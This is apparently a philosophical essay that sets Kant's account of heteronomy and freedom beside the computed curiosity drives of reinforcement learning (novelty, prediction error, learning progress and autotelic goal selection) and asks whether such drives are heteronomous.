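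Ebels-Duggan attributes that narrow choice to Kant's view of desire. If a desire is a mere psychological pressure, a person who acts on it can cite only the fact that they have it. Ebels-Duggan agrees that this describes some people, such as six-year-old Calvin, who stops throwing snowballs at Susie because he wants more Christmas presents. A believer who obeys for the sake of a reward is like Calvin. But a student who has come to love Shakespeare's plays by reading them is different. She can't give an argument that would convert someone who hasn't read them, and no such argument could replace the reading. Still, she isn't repeating her teacher's opinion, because she has seen for herself what is good in the plays.

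Ebels-Duggan argues that love of a person works the same way, and that love of God may too. The believer takes her love to give her access to reasons that would hold even if she did not feel it. An ethics based on such love would then face no *special* problem of heteronomy, because it would be no worse off than a parent's devotion to a child. Lu (2017) makes a related proposal in *Love, Freedom, and Morality in Kant and Dietrich von Hildebrand*. Lu draws on Hildebrand, a twentieth-century Catholic philosopher, to describe love as a response to value, and objects to Kant's treatment of it as an empirical inclination that makes the will unfree.

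Ines could similarly say that her curiosity lets her see why the town's past is worth knowing, as the student's love lets her see what is good in *King Lear*. If so, her neighbour, who finds the deeds tedious, would be missing something, and Ines's principle would no longer depend on a quirk of her psychology.

The comparison shows that a person who acts from love need not be yielding to a pressure, and Kant's account of heteronomy through inclination does not fit her well. But Kant can also bring the charge he made against Wolff. If the believer's law comes from the goodness of God, she finds it in the character of an object, which is how Kant defines heteronomy (4:441), whether or not she can see that the object is good. Ebels-Duggan can accept that this is heteronomy and ask what is wrong with it. Kant's answer has to be that the believer cannot show someone without that love that he is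 bound. Ebels-Duggan would reply that nobody can show this about most of what matters to them, and that it may matter all the same. Kant would still deny that it is a law unless it can bind people who do not love it.

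## Being moved from within and choosing to follow a desire

Ines's curiosity can lie outside reason's lawgiving without forcing her to go to the archive. Readers often merge Kant's case against desire-based principles with his view about what forces people to act, because in both he denies that being internal is enough. He claims that an action is not free merely because its cause lies inside the person, and that a principle is not self-given merely because it rests on the person's own desire. The first claim is about how actions come about and the second is about where a principle gets its authority, and Kant argues for each separately.

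### The clock and the turnspit

Kant argues for the claim about freedom at the end of the Analytic, the part of the second *Critique* that contains the theorems (5:94–101). He begins with the example of a theft. As an event in time, it follows necessarily from what came before it, and nobody has power over the past. So it seems that the thief could not have refrained from stealing, although everyone judges that he ought to have (5:95).

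Some philosophers avoided the difficulty with what Kant calls a comparative notion of freedom. On this notion, an effect is free if the cause that determines it lies within the acting thing. People say that a projectile moves freely in flight because nothing outside is pushing it, and that a clock moves freely because it turns its own hands (5:96). Human actions would then be free because they come from our own ideas and the desires those ideas arouse. Ines would be free on Tuesdays simply because her own wondering takes her to the archive.

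Kant calls this "a wretched subterfuge". He thinks it makes no difference whether the determining grounds lie within the subject or outside him, or whether the inner ones are instinctive or conceived by reason. Each arose in time from an earlier state, in a series that goes back to before Ines was born, so none of it is in her power when she has to act. Kant allows his opponents to speak of "psychological freedom", since the inner causes are ideas rather than mechanical forces. But he thinks morality requires *transcendental* freedom, which is independence from everything empirical and so from all of nature.

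Leibniz had compared the soul to a spiritual automaton, which ideas set in motion as matter sets a machine in motion. Kant replies that if our freedom were only of this kind, it would be no better than "the freedom of a turnspit" (5:97), a device that rotated meat in front of a fire and, once wound up, kept turning by itself. He says that by the mechanism of nature he means only that events follow one another necessarily in time, whatever the things involved are made of.

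A few pages later Kant considers whether God's having created people would destroy their freedom (5:100–101). If a person's actions in time belonged to him as he is in himself, Kant says, he would be like one of the lifelike automata made by the French engineer Jacques de Vaucanson, built and wound up by God, the supreme artist. Self-consciousness would make him a *thinking* automaton, but he would be deceived if he took his sense of his own spontaneity for freedom. The nearest causes of his movements, and a long series behind them, would be internal, but the last and highest would lie "in a foreign hand".

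The turnspit would lack freedom no matter who wound its spring, or whether anyone did. Kant has already argued that even if his whole existence depended on no foreign cause, not even God, the past would still determine his actions at every moment (5:94).

Kant's own solution is that time belongs only to things as they appear to us. The thief had to steal when considered as he appears, but considered as he is in himself, he is outside time and could have refrained. McCarty's commentary *Freedom of the Will* compares such a person to an actor following a script he wrote himself. Kant can therefore call a man free while accepting that someone who knew all his motives and circumstances could calculate his conduct as certainly as an eclipse (5:99).

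Returning the map from duty also has earlier causes when regarded as an event in time, so Kant would have to compare even the best thing Ines ever does to a turnspit. The comparison therefore cannot explain what is wrong with curiosity as a source of principles.

### The compatibilist's answer

Compatibilists hold that a person can act freely even if earlier events determined what she does. Few of them think an internal cause is enough for freedom, and most would agree with Kant that the clock is not free. They would say it lacks control, because its hands turn whether or not there is a reason for them to. Ines, however, would stay at home if a friend were ill, and would stop going if she learned that the deeds were forgeries. Kant's gallows example supports the compatibilists, because the man who called his lust irresistible would resist it if he had a good enough reason.

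Kant anticipates this answer when he adds that it does not matter if the inner grounds are "conceived by reason". The way Ines responds to reasons also has a history that she did not choose. Kant argues that nobody has power over the past and that her action follows necessarily from the past, so she has no power over her action. A compatibilist rejects this inference because he takes "Ines had the power to stay at home" to mean that she would have stayed if she had chosen to, which can be true even if earlier events ensured that she would not choose to. Kant would ask whether she had the power to choose differently, and the compatibilist would reply that responsibility does not require a power to choose independently of everything that has made her who she is.

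This dispute is still open. Kant's premise about the past is hard to deny, but his alternative places free action outside time, where he admits that no one can explain how it works. The turnspit example shows that moving by an inner spring is not enough for freedom, but it does not show that no inner cause could be enough. A compatibilist can say that a being who deliberates differs from a turnspit in the respect that matters. Kant had more respect for the chemist and philosopher Joseph Priestley than for compatibilists, because Priestley accepted that everything is determined and concluded that it is absurd to repent of what one has done (5:98).

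In a note to the *Religion* (6:49–50), Kant does not object to inner grounds of choice as such. He distinguishes *determinism*, the thesis that sufficient inner reasons determine choice, from *predeterminism*, the thesis that the causes of a choice lie in an earlier time. Determinism poses no difficulty for freedom, he says, because freedom does not consist in acting by chance. God's action, for example, is not a matter of chance but is still free, because for God there is no earlier time. Predeterminism threatens freedom because it places the ground of an action in the past.

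### Taking a desire up into a maxim

If Ines is free, her curiosity alone cannot make her go out. In the *Religion*, Kant says that an incentive can determine free choice to an action only if the person has taken it up into his maxim (6:23–24). Henry Allison named this the *incorporation thesis* in *Kant's Theory of Freedom* (1990), and many Kant scholars now take it for granted.

According to Allison, a desire is not by itself a reason for acting. It becomes one only when the person adopts a rule of satisfying it, and adopting that rule is a spontaneous act, not a further effect of the desire. On a Tuesday evening, Ines feels drawn to the archive. If she goes, it is because she has treated this attraction as a good enough reason under her maxim about free evenings. She need not recite the maxim to herself, but she has to be acting on it. Kant offers some support for this view in the *Metaphysics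 of Morals*, where he says that other people can force me to do things that serve an end, but cannot force me to make the end my own (6:381). Having an end at all is, he says, "an act of the freedom of the agent, not an effect of physical nature" (6:385).

Viljanen (2020), in *Kant on Moral Agency*, accepts that people often take up their desires in this way but denies that they always do. He thinks it obvious that someone can sincerely adopt a principle of healthy eating and then eat a piece of cake on impulse. On his reading, moral maxims, prudential maxims and inclinations can each determine a person to act, and inclinations can do so without any maxim. He argues that the sentence in the *Religion* concerns only the power of choice, which is one part of the faculty of desire, and that an impulse can still bypass choice in someone who is able to choose maxims.

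The passages Viljanen collects are suggestive but not decisive. Kant says that an action can conform to duty even if inclinations alone determined the will (5:81), but he also defines the will as a capacity to act on principles, so he may be assuming a maxim there. In lecture notes that go back to the 1770s, he tells his students that doing evil from maxims is worse than doing it from inclination. In the *Anthropology*, he praises people who act on firm principles instead of darting about like a swarm of gnats (7:292), but someone who adopted a new maxim every day could also dart about.

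Kant's distinction between emotions and passions (6:407–408) supports Viljanen better. An emotion, such as a burst of anger, comes before reflection and makes it difficult or even impossible. A passion, such as settled hatred, is calm enough to let a person form principles on it. An act done in a burst of anger does seem to be guided by no maxim. But Kant also says that a person must judge himself able to overcome his impulses at once, not merely at some future time (6:380). If an impulse can make him act without his choosing to, it is hard to see why he should believe this, or why others should blame him for what he did. Viljanen can blame him for not having acquired the strength to resist, but that is a different fault from the act itself.

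It is also somewhat unclear which maxim Kant means. He makes the remark about incentives while defending the view that every person is either morally good or morally evil, so he may mean the fundamental maxim that ranks duty and self-love, not a separate maxim for each action. On that reading, we can infer less about ordinary actions from the remark than Allison supposes.

Ines's case does not depend on how this dispute turns out. Viljanen concedes in a note that a habitual desire could hardly determine anyone except through a maxim, and Ines's curiosity, which has kept her at the archive for two winters, is habitual. If Viljanen is right about the cake, the man who ate it had no principle, so there is no question of whether it was self-given. Ines does have a principle, and the incorporation thesis explains how her desire can supply it without forcing her to act.

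### Sidgwick's objection

But if Ines freely chooses to follow her curiosity, it seems odd to call her principle heteronomous. Henry Sidgwick's worry about the responsibility of wrongdoers is part of a wider objection of this kind. In *The Kantian Conception of Free Will*, he argues that Kant uses "freedom" in two senses without noticing. A person has what Sidgwick calls Good or Rational Freedom to the extent that she follows reason, but she shows Neutral or Moral Freedom as much in choosing wrong as in choosing right.

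Sidgwick finds Neutral Freedom wherever Kant discusses responsibility. The thief must be free when he steals, or nobody could blame him. Sidgwick finds Good Freedom in the *Groundwork*, where Kant says that a free will must be a causality according to immutable laws and identifies those laws with morality (4:446–447). On that definition, a person who breaks the moral law cannot be acting freely.

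Sidgwick thinks Kant has to choose between Good Freedom and Neutral Freedom, and that he loses his account of responsibility if he keeps only Good Freedom. If he keeps Neutral Freedom instead, the scoundrel expresses himself in his timeless choice of a bad life as fully as the saint does in choosing a good one, and the saint's actions in time are just as subject to physical causes as the scoundrel's. Kant could then no longer say that someone who gives in to desire becomes subject to the laws of "a brute outer world" while someone who does her duty realises her true self. Sidgwick concludes that the whole topic of heteronomy "will have to be abandoned or profoundly modified". In *Methods of Ethics*, he also complains that calling rational action free tends to obscure what people disagree about when they argue about free will.

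Ware, in *Kant on Freedom*, traces the objection to critics of the late 1780s and 1790s, about a century before Sidgwick published it. J. A. H. Ulrich argued in 1788 that if the moral law is the causal law of a free will, Kant has only replaced natural necessity with another kind. Karl Leonhard Reinhold worried that no one would then be responsible for evil, and proposed defining freedom as the capacity to choose for or against the law. C. A. L. Creuzer replied in 1793 that if nothing explains why a person chooses one way or the other, her choice is mere chance.

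Ware thinks that Kant always sided with necessity. On his reading, freedom is a power to initiate action from oneself that a person can exercise only through the moral law. People still act immorally and are answerable for it, but their immoral actions express no genuine ability, and nobody can explain them. This reading fits Kant's late statement that freedom of choice cannot be defined as the ability to choose for or against the law (6:226). It fits less well with the note in the *Religion*, where Kant says that freedom requires both an action and its opposite to be in the person's power when she acts (6:50).

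### Making a choice and supplying the law

Kant can answer the objection about Ines without settling that question, because he can distinguish making a choice from supplying the law that guides it. If the councillors of a small town vote, without being forced to, to adopt whatever traffic rules a neighbouring city passes, the choice is theirs. They can reverse it next month, and the townspeople can blame them for the results. But the city's decisions, not theirs, explain why the speed limit is thirty.

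Ines's choice is like the vote. She decides that her curiosity will guide her free evenings, and she is responsible for that decision. But what she should do under her maxim, and whether she still has reason to do it, depend on what happens to interest her. The comparison is imperfect because her curiosity, unlike the city, does not pass rules. Ines works out the rules about maps and handwriting herself, but they are only precepts for getting what she already wants.

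In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant assigns these two roles to two aspects of the faculty of desire (6:226). Laws come from the will in the strict sense (*Wille*), and maxims come from the power of choice (*Willkür*). In human beings, the power of choice is free. The will in the strict sense is neither free nor unfree, because it gives laws for maxims and does not choose actions. Ines's *Willkür* adopts a maxim that her *Wille* did not require, so her principle can be both freely chosen and heteronomous. Kant did not draw the distinction this clearly in 1785 or 1788, so Sidgwick's complaint about the earlier wording stands.

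A defender of Ines may say that her choice is enough to make the principle self-given, since nothing obliged her to let curiosity count. But she must have had some ground for choosing as she did. Sidgwick points out that Kant rejects what he calls Capricious Freedom, the power to act without a motive that Thomas Reid defended. If her ground was that finding things out delights her, her maxim depends on her particular constitution, and Theorem I applies. If her ground was that anyone could will the maxim as a law, the maxim no longer rests on her curiosity. If she had no ground at all, her choice was arbitrary, and adopting the maxim did not oblige her to keep it.

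People often find Kant inspiring because he seems to promise that they are free when they do right and slaves when they follow their desires. Sidgwick expected Kant's readers to be sorry to lose this idea, and this answer gives it up. If heteronomy concerns only the source of a principle, the man who leaves a speech to be on time for dinner is no more a slave than the man who stays to the end out of duty. Kant's remarks about the proper self encourage the idea that he is, but no step in Theorems I to IV depends on it. Giving it up is a profound modification of the kind Sidgwick asked for, but it leaves the argument against desire-based principles as strong as it was.

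### Holding one claim without the other

The premises of Theorem I concern what a person can know before experience and whether a susceptibility holds for every rational being. They don't mention free will. Kant turns to freedom only after Theorem III, when he asks what a will would have to be like if the mere form of a law could determine it (5:28–29). A strict determinist like Priestley could therefore accept Theorem I without changing his mind about repentance. He could say that past causes gave him his love of chemistry and now drive him to his laboratory, and that this love obliges nobody to study gases.

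Conversely, a person can be as free as Kant requires and still take her law from something other than her own reason. Crusius believed that people have a freedom of choice that no prior cause determines, and he would have agreed with Kant that a turnspit is not free. But Crusius founded duty on God's will, so Kant lists his principle among the heteronomous ones.

In a note to the Preface of the second *Critique*, Kant says that freedom is the ground of the moral law's existence and that we come to know we are free through the moral law (5:4). He also says that no moral law is possible without transcendental freedom (5:97). On his view, then, someone who rejects transcendental freedom must also reject the moral law. But she, like anyone else who denies practical laws, would still have no reason to treat desires as a source of them.

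She could instead reject the connection and keep the law. Sidgwick allows that a person may still hold that reason tells us to act, out of pure regard for reason, on maxims we can will as universal laws, and that we are free to disobey. He thinks this view can preserve the most important parts of Kant's morality. A compatibilist with his own account of "free to disobey" could accept it too, and would then have the same grounds as Kant for denying that curiosity can be the source of a duty.

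A defender of curiosity therefore gains little by winning the argument about the clock. If the compatibilist is right, Ines acts freely when her own curiosity takes her to the archive, and she deserves credit for what she finds there. But her neighbour, who finds the deeds tedious, still has no duty to read them.

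## How curiosity, novelty and learning-progress drives are computed

Since the early 1990s, engineers have built artificial agents with drives they call curiosity. Ines's friends can only infer her curiosity from what she does and says, but these drives are formulas, so anyone who reads one can separate what the designer fixed in advance from what the agent's own history contributes. Kant asks what a person's principle finally rests on, and both parts matter for asking the same about an agent's choices.

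### Policy, reward and return

The drives belong to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. At each step the program, or *agent*, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule that gives an action for each situation, or a probability for each possible action in that situation. The policy can be a table in a small problem, but in a large one it is usually a neural network. Training then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

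The *return* is the total reward from now on. Designers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 adds 1 to the return if it comes at the next step, 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. A well-trained agent will therefore pass up a reward of 0.5 now to get a reward of 1 two steps later. Training changes the policy in the direction that raises the expected return.

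An *extrinsic* reward comes from the task, like the points in a video game. Such rewards are often rare. If an agent has to cross nine rooms before it scores anything, nearly everything it tries earns zero, and it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add an *intrinsic* reward, which the agent's program computes from its own records. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, a 2019 comparison of such methods, writes the total as

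r = e + β·i

where e is the extrinsic reward, i the intrinsic reward, and β a positive number that the designer chooses to set how much i counts. The word "intrinsic" tells us only which program does the computing; whether the reward lies inside the agent is a separate question.

### Novelty

The simplest intrinsic reward is a bonus for going where the agent has seldom been:

i = 1/√N

A novelty reward can be computed as 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited a place. The first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. The designer has decided that rarity earns reward, how fast the reward shrinks, and what counts as the same place, while the agent's history supplies only the count.

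Some designers have used a bonus of 1/N, which falls to 0.01 by the hundredth visit. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) cites a proof by Kolter and Ng that no method whose bonus stays below a constant divided by N can guarantee near-optimal learning, because the agent explores too little. Using the square root is therefore an engineering decision about how long the agent should explore.

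Counting breaks down when the agent's input is a camera image, since it may never receive exactly the same image twice. The 2016 paper replaces the count with a *pseudo-count*. A statistical model, trained on the images so far, assigns the current image a probability ρ. After one more round of training on that image, it would assign a higher probability ρ′. The pseudo-count is roughly

N̂ = 1/(ρ′/ρ − 1)

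If the probability rises from 0.010 to 0.012, the image is still quite new to the model, the pseudo-count is 5 and the bonus is about 0.45. If it rises only to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is 100 and the bonus is 0.1. So the agent can earn a small bonus in a room it has never entered if the room looks like many others. The designer no longer lists the places, but still chooses the statistical model, which determines which images count as similar.

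### Prediction error

The second kind of drive rewards the agent for being wrong about what happens next. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, trained one network to predict the result of each action and paid the agent in proportion to the network's error:

i = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here s′ is the situation after the action, φ(s′) is a list of 288 numbers that summarises it, and φ̂(s′) is the network's prediction of that list. The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences between the two lists, and η is a scaling factor.

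Pathak and colleagues used a summary because predicting every pixel would reward the agent for the wrong things. In their example, an agent watches leaves move in a breeze. Nobody can predict where each leaf will be, so the error would stay high and the agent would keep collecting reward. They therefore trained the summary on a different task, working out from two successive images which action the agent had taken between them. Leaves don't help with this task, so the training doesn't favor including them in the summary.

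The formula takes a situation, an action and the next situation, and returns a single number. The designers fixed the two prediction tasks, the size of the networks and η. The agent's history determines the networks' weights, so a corridor that yields a high reward on the first day yields almost none once the network predicts it well.

Pathak and colleagues tested the drive in a maze of nine rooms, where the agent scored a point only for finding a vest. When agents started 350 steps from the vest, those without the drive never succeeded, while those with the drive reached a perfect score in 66 per cent of runs, though the researchers ran each method only three times. They also trained an agent on *Super Mario Bros.* without any game score, and it crossed more than 30 per cent of the first level. It learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying cut it off from the parts of the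 game it could not yet predict.

The reward can also run out. The agent trained on the first level covered an average distance of 319 on the third level without further training. After another 1.5 million rounds of training there with the drive as its only reward, it covered only 97.5. It could not get past a difficult spot and already predicted everything before it, so it got almost no reward to learn from and its policy deteriorated. Pathak and colleagues call this "vaguely analogous to boredom". The analogy is loose because a bored person looks for something else to do, and this agent did not.

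Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, simplified the idea. They set up a *target* network with random weights and never changed them. A second network, the *predictor*, learns to reproduce the target's output f(x) for each image x that the agent encounters, and the reward is its error:

i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The target's outputs are meaningless in themselves. The predictor matches them well only for images like those it has trained on, so its error measures how unfamiliar an image is. With this error as their only reward, agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which points are very rare. With the game score added, the best agent often found 22. This drive is also called curiosity, although it leads the agent to learn only how a random network behaves. *Exploration by Random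 Distribution Distillation* (2025) modifies the method by replacing the target's fixed output with samples from a normal distribution, to make the bonus more consistent.

### The noisy television

A prediction error can be large because the agent has seen little of something or because the thing is random. If the agent's surroundings include a television that shows static, every picture is new and practice never makes the next one predictable, so an agent rewarded for its errors should stay in front of the screen. For many years this was only a thought experiment.

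In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) designed a maze to produce this problem, which they had not run into while training agents on prediction error alone in 54 simulated environments, mostly Atari games. The maze had nine rooms, and the agent started in the one furthest from the goal. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it earned a point only for reaching the goal. Agents with only this reward never found the goal, while agents that also had the prediction-error reward typically learned to reach it every time. The team then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel.

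The television drastically slowed learning, though some agents that trained for long enough still came to reach the goal consistently. The experiment shows that this kind of reward can trap an agent in a maze built to contain such a trap, but it does not show how often an agent would meet one elsewhere.

The result seems to conflict with an earlier test in which Pathak and colleagues covered 40 per cent of the agent's view with white noise and it still achieved a perfect score. The noise in that test had nothing to do with the agent's actions, so a summary trained to identify those actions could leave it out. In the newer test, the agent can change the channel, and the picture that follows is evidence that it did. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes this as giving the agent a remote control.

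Random network distillation was supposed to avoid the trap, because the target network always gives the same output for the same image, so there is nothing random to predict. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) later ran a maze test in which the agent carried the television with it and could watch at any time. The random-network reward was still highest for watching television. One likely reason is that the television keeps showing pictures the predictor was not trained on, and the reward does not separate new pictures that help the agent make progress from those that do not. An agent with no intrinsic reward did about as well in this maze as the best curious agent.

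### Learning progress

A third kind of drive, learning progress, rewards the agent when its prediction errors fall, however large they are. According to *How to Stay Curious*, Jürgen Schmidhuber first used prediction error itself as a reward, ran into trouble with random environments, and in 1991 proposed rewarding a reduction in error instead. The agent then gets no reward for watching static, because its error there never falls, or for watching a bare wall, because its error is already near zero.

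Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, turned the idea into a working system for robots:

i = (mean error earlier) − (mean error now)

Each mean covers about 25 predictions, and the earlier one ends 15 predictions before the later one. The averaging keeps a single lucky guess from looking like learning.

The difficulty is deciding which errors to compare. Suppose a robot tries to grip a toy, which it predicts badly, and then looks at a wall, which it predicts well. Its error has dropped, but it has learned nothing, and a robot rewarded for such drops would keep switching between activities. Oudeyer and colleagues solved this by having the robot sort its experiences into regions. It starts with one region covering every combination of sensor readings and movements. When a region contains too many experiences, the robot splits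 it in two so that the experiences on each side are as alike as possible. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of errors, and the robot compares errors only within a region.

The designers chose the robot's sensors and movements, the rule for splitting regions, the lengths of the averages, and learning progress as the quantity to maximise. The regions and the errors came from the robot's history. Oudeyer and colleagues call the result a drive in the same sense as those that maintain an animal's food level or body heat, except that it concerns "an abstract dynamic cognitive variable".

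Researchers placed a robot on a baby's play mat among objects it could learn to handle, with movements such as biting and bashing. The robot first spent its time on what was easy to learn and later moved on to harder things, while avoiding situations in which it could learn nothing. Nobody had programmed that sequence of stages. To simplify the task, the researchers had the robot maximise only its next reward instead of its total future reward, so the stages did not come from a long-term plan.

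Learning progress was long hard to use on a large scale. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues wrote that they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure it, which is partly why they used prediction error despite its known weakness.

### Three rooms, one record

Suppose an agent can enter three rooms. One has a screen showing static, one has a puzzle that the agent is gradually solving, and one is a bare corridor. The agent records its visits to each room and its last two prediction errors there.

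| Room | Visits | Last two errors | Novelty (1/√N) | Prediction error | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy screen | 9 | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Puzzle | 16 | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Corridor | 4 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

For simplicity, the agent enters whichever room would give it the most reward at the next step, and it assumes its next prediction error will equal its latest one. With a novelty bonus, it goes to the corridor, although it has almost nothing left to learn there. With a reward for prediction error, it goes to the screen, and with a reward for learning progress, it goes to the puzzle.

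The three drives also lead to different long-run behaviour. The novelty agent stays in the corridor until it has been there nine times, matching the screen. It then alternates between the two until each has sixteen visits, after which it visits all three rooms equally often. The prediction-error agent never leaves the screen, because its error there stays at 1.0. The learning-progress agent works at the puzzle while its errors fall, perhaps to 0.2 and then 0.15, and its reward shrinks to 0.1 and then 0.05. When the errors stop falling, all three rooms give zero reward, so the drive no longer favours any of them.

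Which room an agent enters depends on both its record and its formula. The three agents have the same record but don't all enter the same room. And if the novelty agent had visited the corridor 25 times instead of four, its novelty bonus there would be 0.2, and it would go to the screen.

When an extrinsic reward is added, the agent's choice also depends on β, the weight the designer gives to the intrinsic reward. Suppose the corridor also gives a reward of 0.3 for some task. If β is 1, the learning-progress agent compares 0.3 in the corridor with 0.2 at the puzzle and enters the corridor. If β is 2, the puzzle is worth 0.4 and the agent goes there instead. The designer has changed the agent's choice without changing its history or the way it measures learning.

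### Agents that choose their own goals

In all these examples, the drive rewards the agent directly for what it does. In an *autotelic* agent, a drive can instead determine which goals the agent pursues. The word combines the *autos* of *autonomy* with the Greek *telos* (end or goal). *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey by Cédric Colas and colleagues, uses it for agents that generate their own goals and learning signals. If an engineer supplies the goals, the agent is not autotelic, however well it learns to reach them.

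*Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) identifies three parts of an autotelic agent. The first is a probability distribution over goals, from which the agent draws one at the start of each attempt. The second is a policy that takes the goal as part of its input, so one network can act differently depending on whether the goal is to pick up a cup or open a door. The third is a reward function that rewards the agent only for reaching the current goal. After each attempt, the program updates the policy and may also update the probabilities of the goals.

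Learning progress is a natural way to set those probabilities. If the agent's success rate on a goal is rising, the program draws that goal more often. Once the agent has mastered the goal, the rate stops rising and the program draws other goals instead. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu and Yuan, 2022) describes the result as a curriculum that the agent makes for itself, moving from easier to harder goals until it has mastered everything achievable.

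### Language models that choose goals by learning progress

*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to an agent whose policy is a small language model, a neural network trained on text, with 248 million weights. The agent acts in a text-only environment called Little-Zoo. It reads a description of the objects in a scene and has eight actions, such as moving to an object, picking it up or putting it down. Its goals are instructions like "grow lion". It can grow plants with water, herbivores with plants, and carnivores with herbivores, so a goal is impossible if the scene lacks something needed along the way.

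The agent had 25,000 goals, of which 80 per cent were impossible. Another 16 per cent only required picking something up, while 0.1 per cent, about 25 goals, involved growing a carnivore. An agent that drew goals at random would spend most of its attempts on impossible goals and hardly ever practise growing a carnivore, the hardest skill.

MAGELLAN addresses this with a second copy of the language model, which the team trained to estimate the agent's probability of success, C(g), on any goal g. The program also stores earlier versions of this estimator and calculates

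progress on g = |C now(g) − C earlier(g)|

The absolute value bars make a fall count as much as a rise, so the agent also returns to goals it is forgetting. The program then draws goals in proportion to this number, so three goals scoring 0.3, 0.1 and 0 would be drawn 75, 25 and 0 per cent of the time. It also makes some draws at random, so that goals with no measured progress still get a chance. The random share starts at 100 per cent of draws and falls to 20 per cent.

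The estimator has an advantage over a separate tally for each goal because it works on the wording of goals. When the agent gets better at growing one plant, the estimate for similar plants changes too, even if the agent has never tried them.

Gaven and colleagues ran the experiment from eight random starting points. They trained each agent for 500,000 attempts and tested it every 5,000 attempts on 64 goals from each category. They compared MAGELLAN with random choice, with a separate tally for each goal, and with tallies for groups of goals that the researchers had sorted by hand. MAGELLAN was the only method without hand-sorted groups that reached at least 90 per cent success in every category. The method with hand-sorted groups learned faster, largely because the researchers had put all the impossible goals in one group, which was easy to discard. On goals that the agents had not seen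 in training, MAGELLAN's estimates of success were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for the separate tallies and 0.09 for the hand-sorted groups.

The results support the claim that a language model can estimate its own progress well enough to organise its practice. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising them to open-ended learning in the real world, since they used a small model in a tightly controlled setting. The agent also chose goals only in a limited sense. The researchers drew up the list of 25,000 goals, the environment determined what counted as success, and the formula turned the record of successes into probabilities. The agent's history affected only the order in which it practised.

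Other researchers let a language model write its own goals. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) studies an agent that proposes and carries out its own tasks and keeps notes in files for later. It needs no list of goals or measure of progress. But the paper points out that the agent's implementation or its system prompt (its developers' standing instructions) always constrains the goals it comes up with, even when the instruction is as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment". *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that a model's choices may also differ from a person's.

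*Is this machine playing?* (2026) observes that curiosity methods and goal-generating systems both use an engineered signal, such as novelty, prediction error or learning progress, to define what counts as progress. Its own experiment omits this signal and tests whether language-model agents take up activities of their own in a simulated world created after the models were trained. Any activities they take up are not driven by a curiosity formula, but the models still bring whatever tendencies they acquired in training.

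## Whether a computed drive is heteronomous

A novelty bonus, a prediction-error reward and a learning-progress reward all fix what counts as success before the agent has done anything. Success is reaching a rarely visited place, making a wrong prediction or reducing error. These formulas set an object for the agent even though they don't specify a particular room. Happiness doesn't specify a particular object either, yet Kant treats the pursuit of it as a material principle. A person's feelings determine which things make her happy, much as an agent's record determines which room earns the most reward.

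### Theorem I applied to the drives

Suppose a being adopts the maxim "I enter whichever room promises the most learning progress" because its reward measures learning progress. The reward comes before the maxim and is its condition. Knowing that the being can predict and plan is not enough to tell which reward it has. We would have to read its program or watch what it does. The maxim also doesn't hold for every being with the same abilities, since agents with identical records can enter different rooms if their reward formulas differ. The maxim meets all the premises of Theorem I, so it is material and cannot be a law, even for the being that adopts it.

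An agent can learn without any reward for learning. For example, a predictor improves on whatever images reach it, even if the designers train the policy only on a game score. The drive to learn is separate from the ability to learn, and a designer has to add it. A defender therefore cannot treat learning progress as a special case on the grounds that any being that learns must care about learning.

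Calling a computed drive's reward "intrinsic" does not show that the drive is autonomous, because Kant counts even principles grounded in a person's own feelings or talents as heteronomous.

In the *Groundwork*, Kant also says that when an object governs a will, the thought of the action never determines that will directly, but only through the incentive that "the foreseen effect of the action" supplies (4:444). Many reinforcement-learning agents choose in much this way. They keep an estimate, called the *action value*, of the return that will follow each available action, and they take the action with the highest estimate. If two actions have the same value, the agent has no ground for preferring either, however else they differ.

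### The book, the hunt and β

Kant describes a man who returns an instructive book unread so as not to miss a hunt. An agent with a computed curiosity drive could face the same choice. Its total reward is again r = e + β·i, where e is the outside reward, i is the curiosity reward, and β is the weight on curiosity. Suppose the book gives an outside reward of 0 and a curiosity reward of 0.6, while the hunt gives 0.5 and 0.1.

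| β | Book (0 + β × 0.6) | Hunt (0.5 + β × 0.1) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.55 | Hunt |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Tie |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.70 | Book |

The book is ahead whenever β is greater than 1 and the hunt whenever β is less than 1.

Kant's four measures of an enjoyment (its size, duration, ease and repeatability) all have counterparts in the calculation of the return. The hunt and the book tie at β = 1, but suppose the hunt yields its reward of 0.6 at two successive steps and the book yields its reward only once. With a discount factor of 0.9, the hunt is worth 0.6 + 0.54 = 1.14, more than the book's 0.6. If there is only an even chance that the hunt will take place, its expected value halves to 0.57, slightly less than the book's. Repeating either activity would add terms to its sum.

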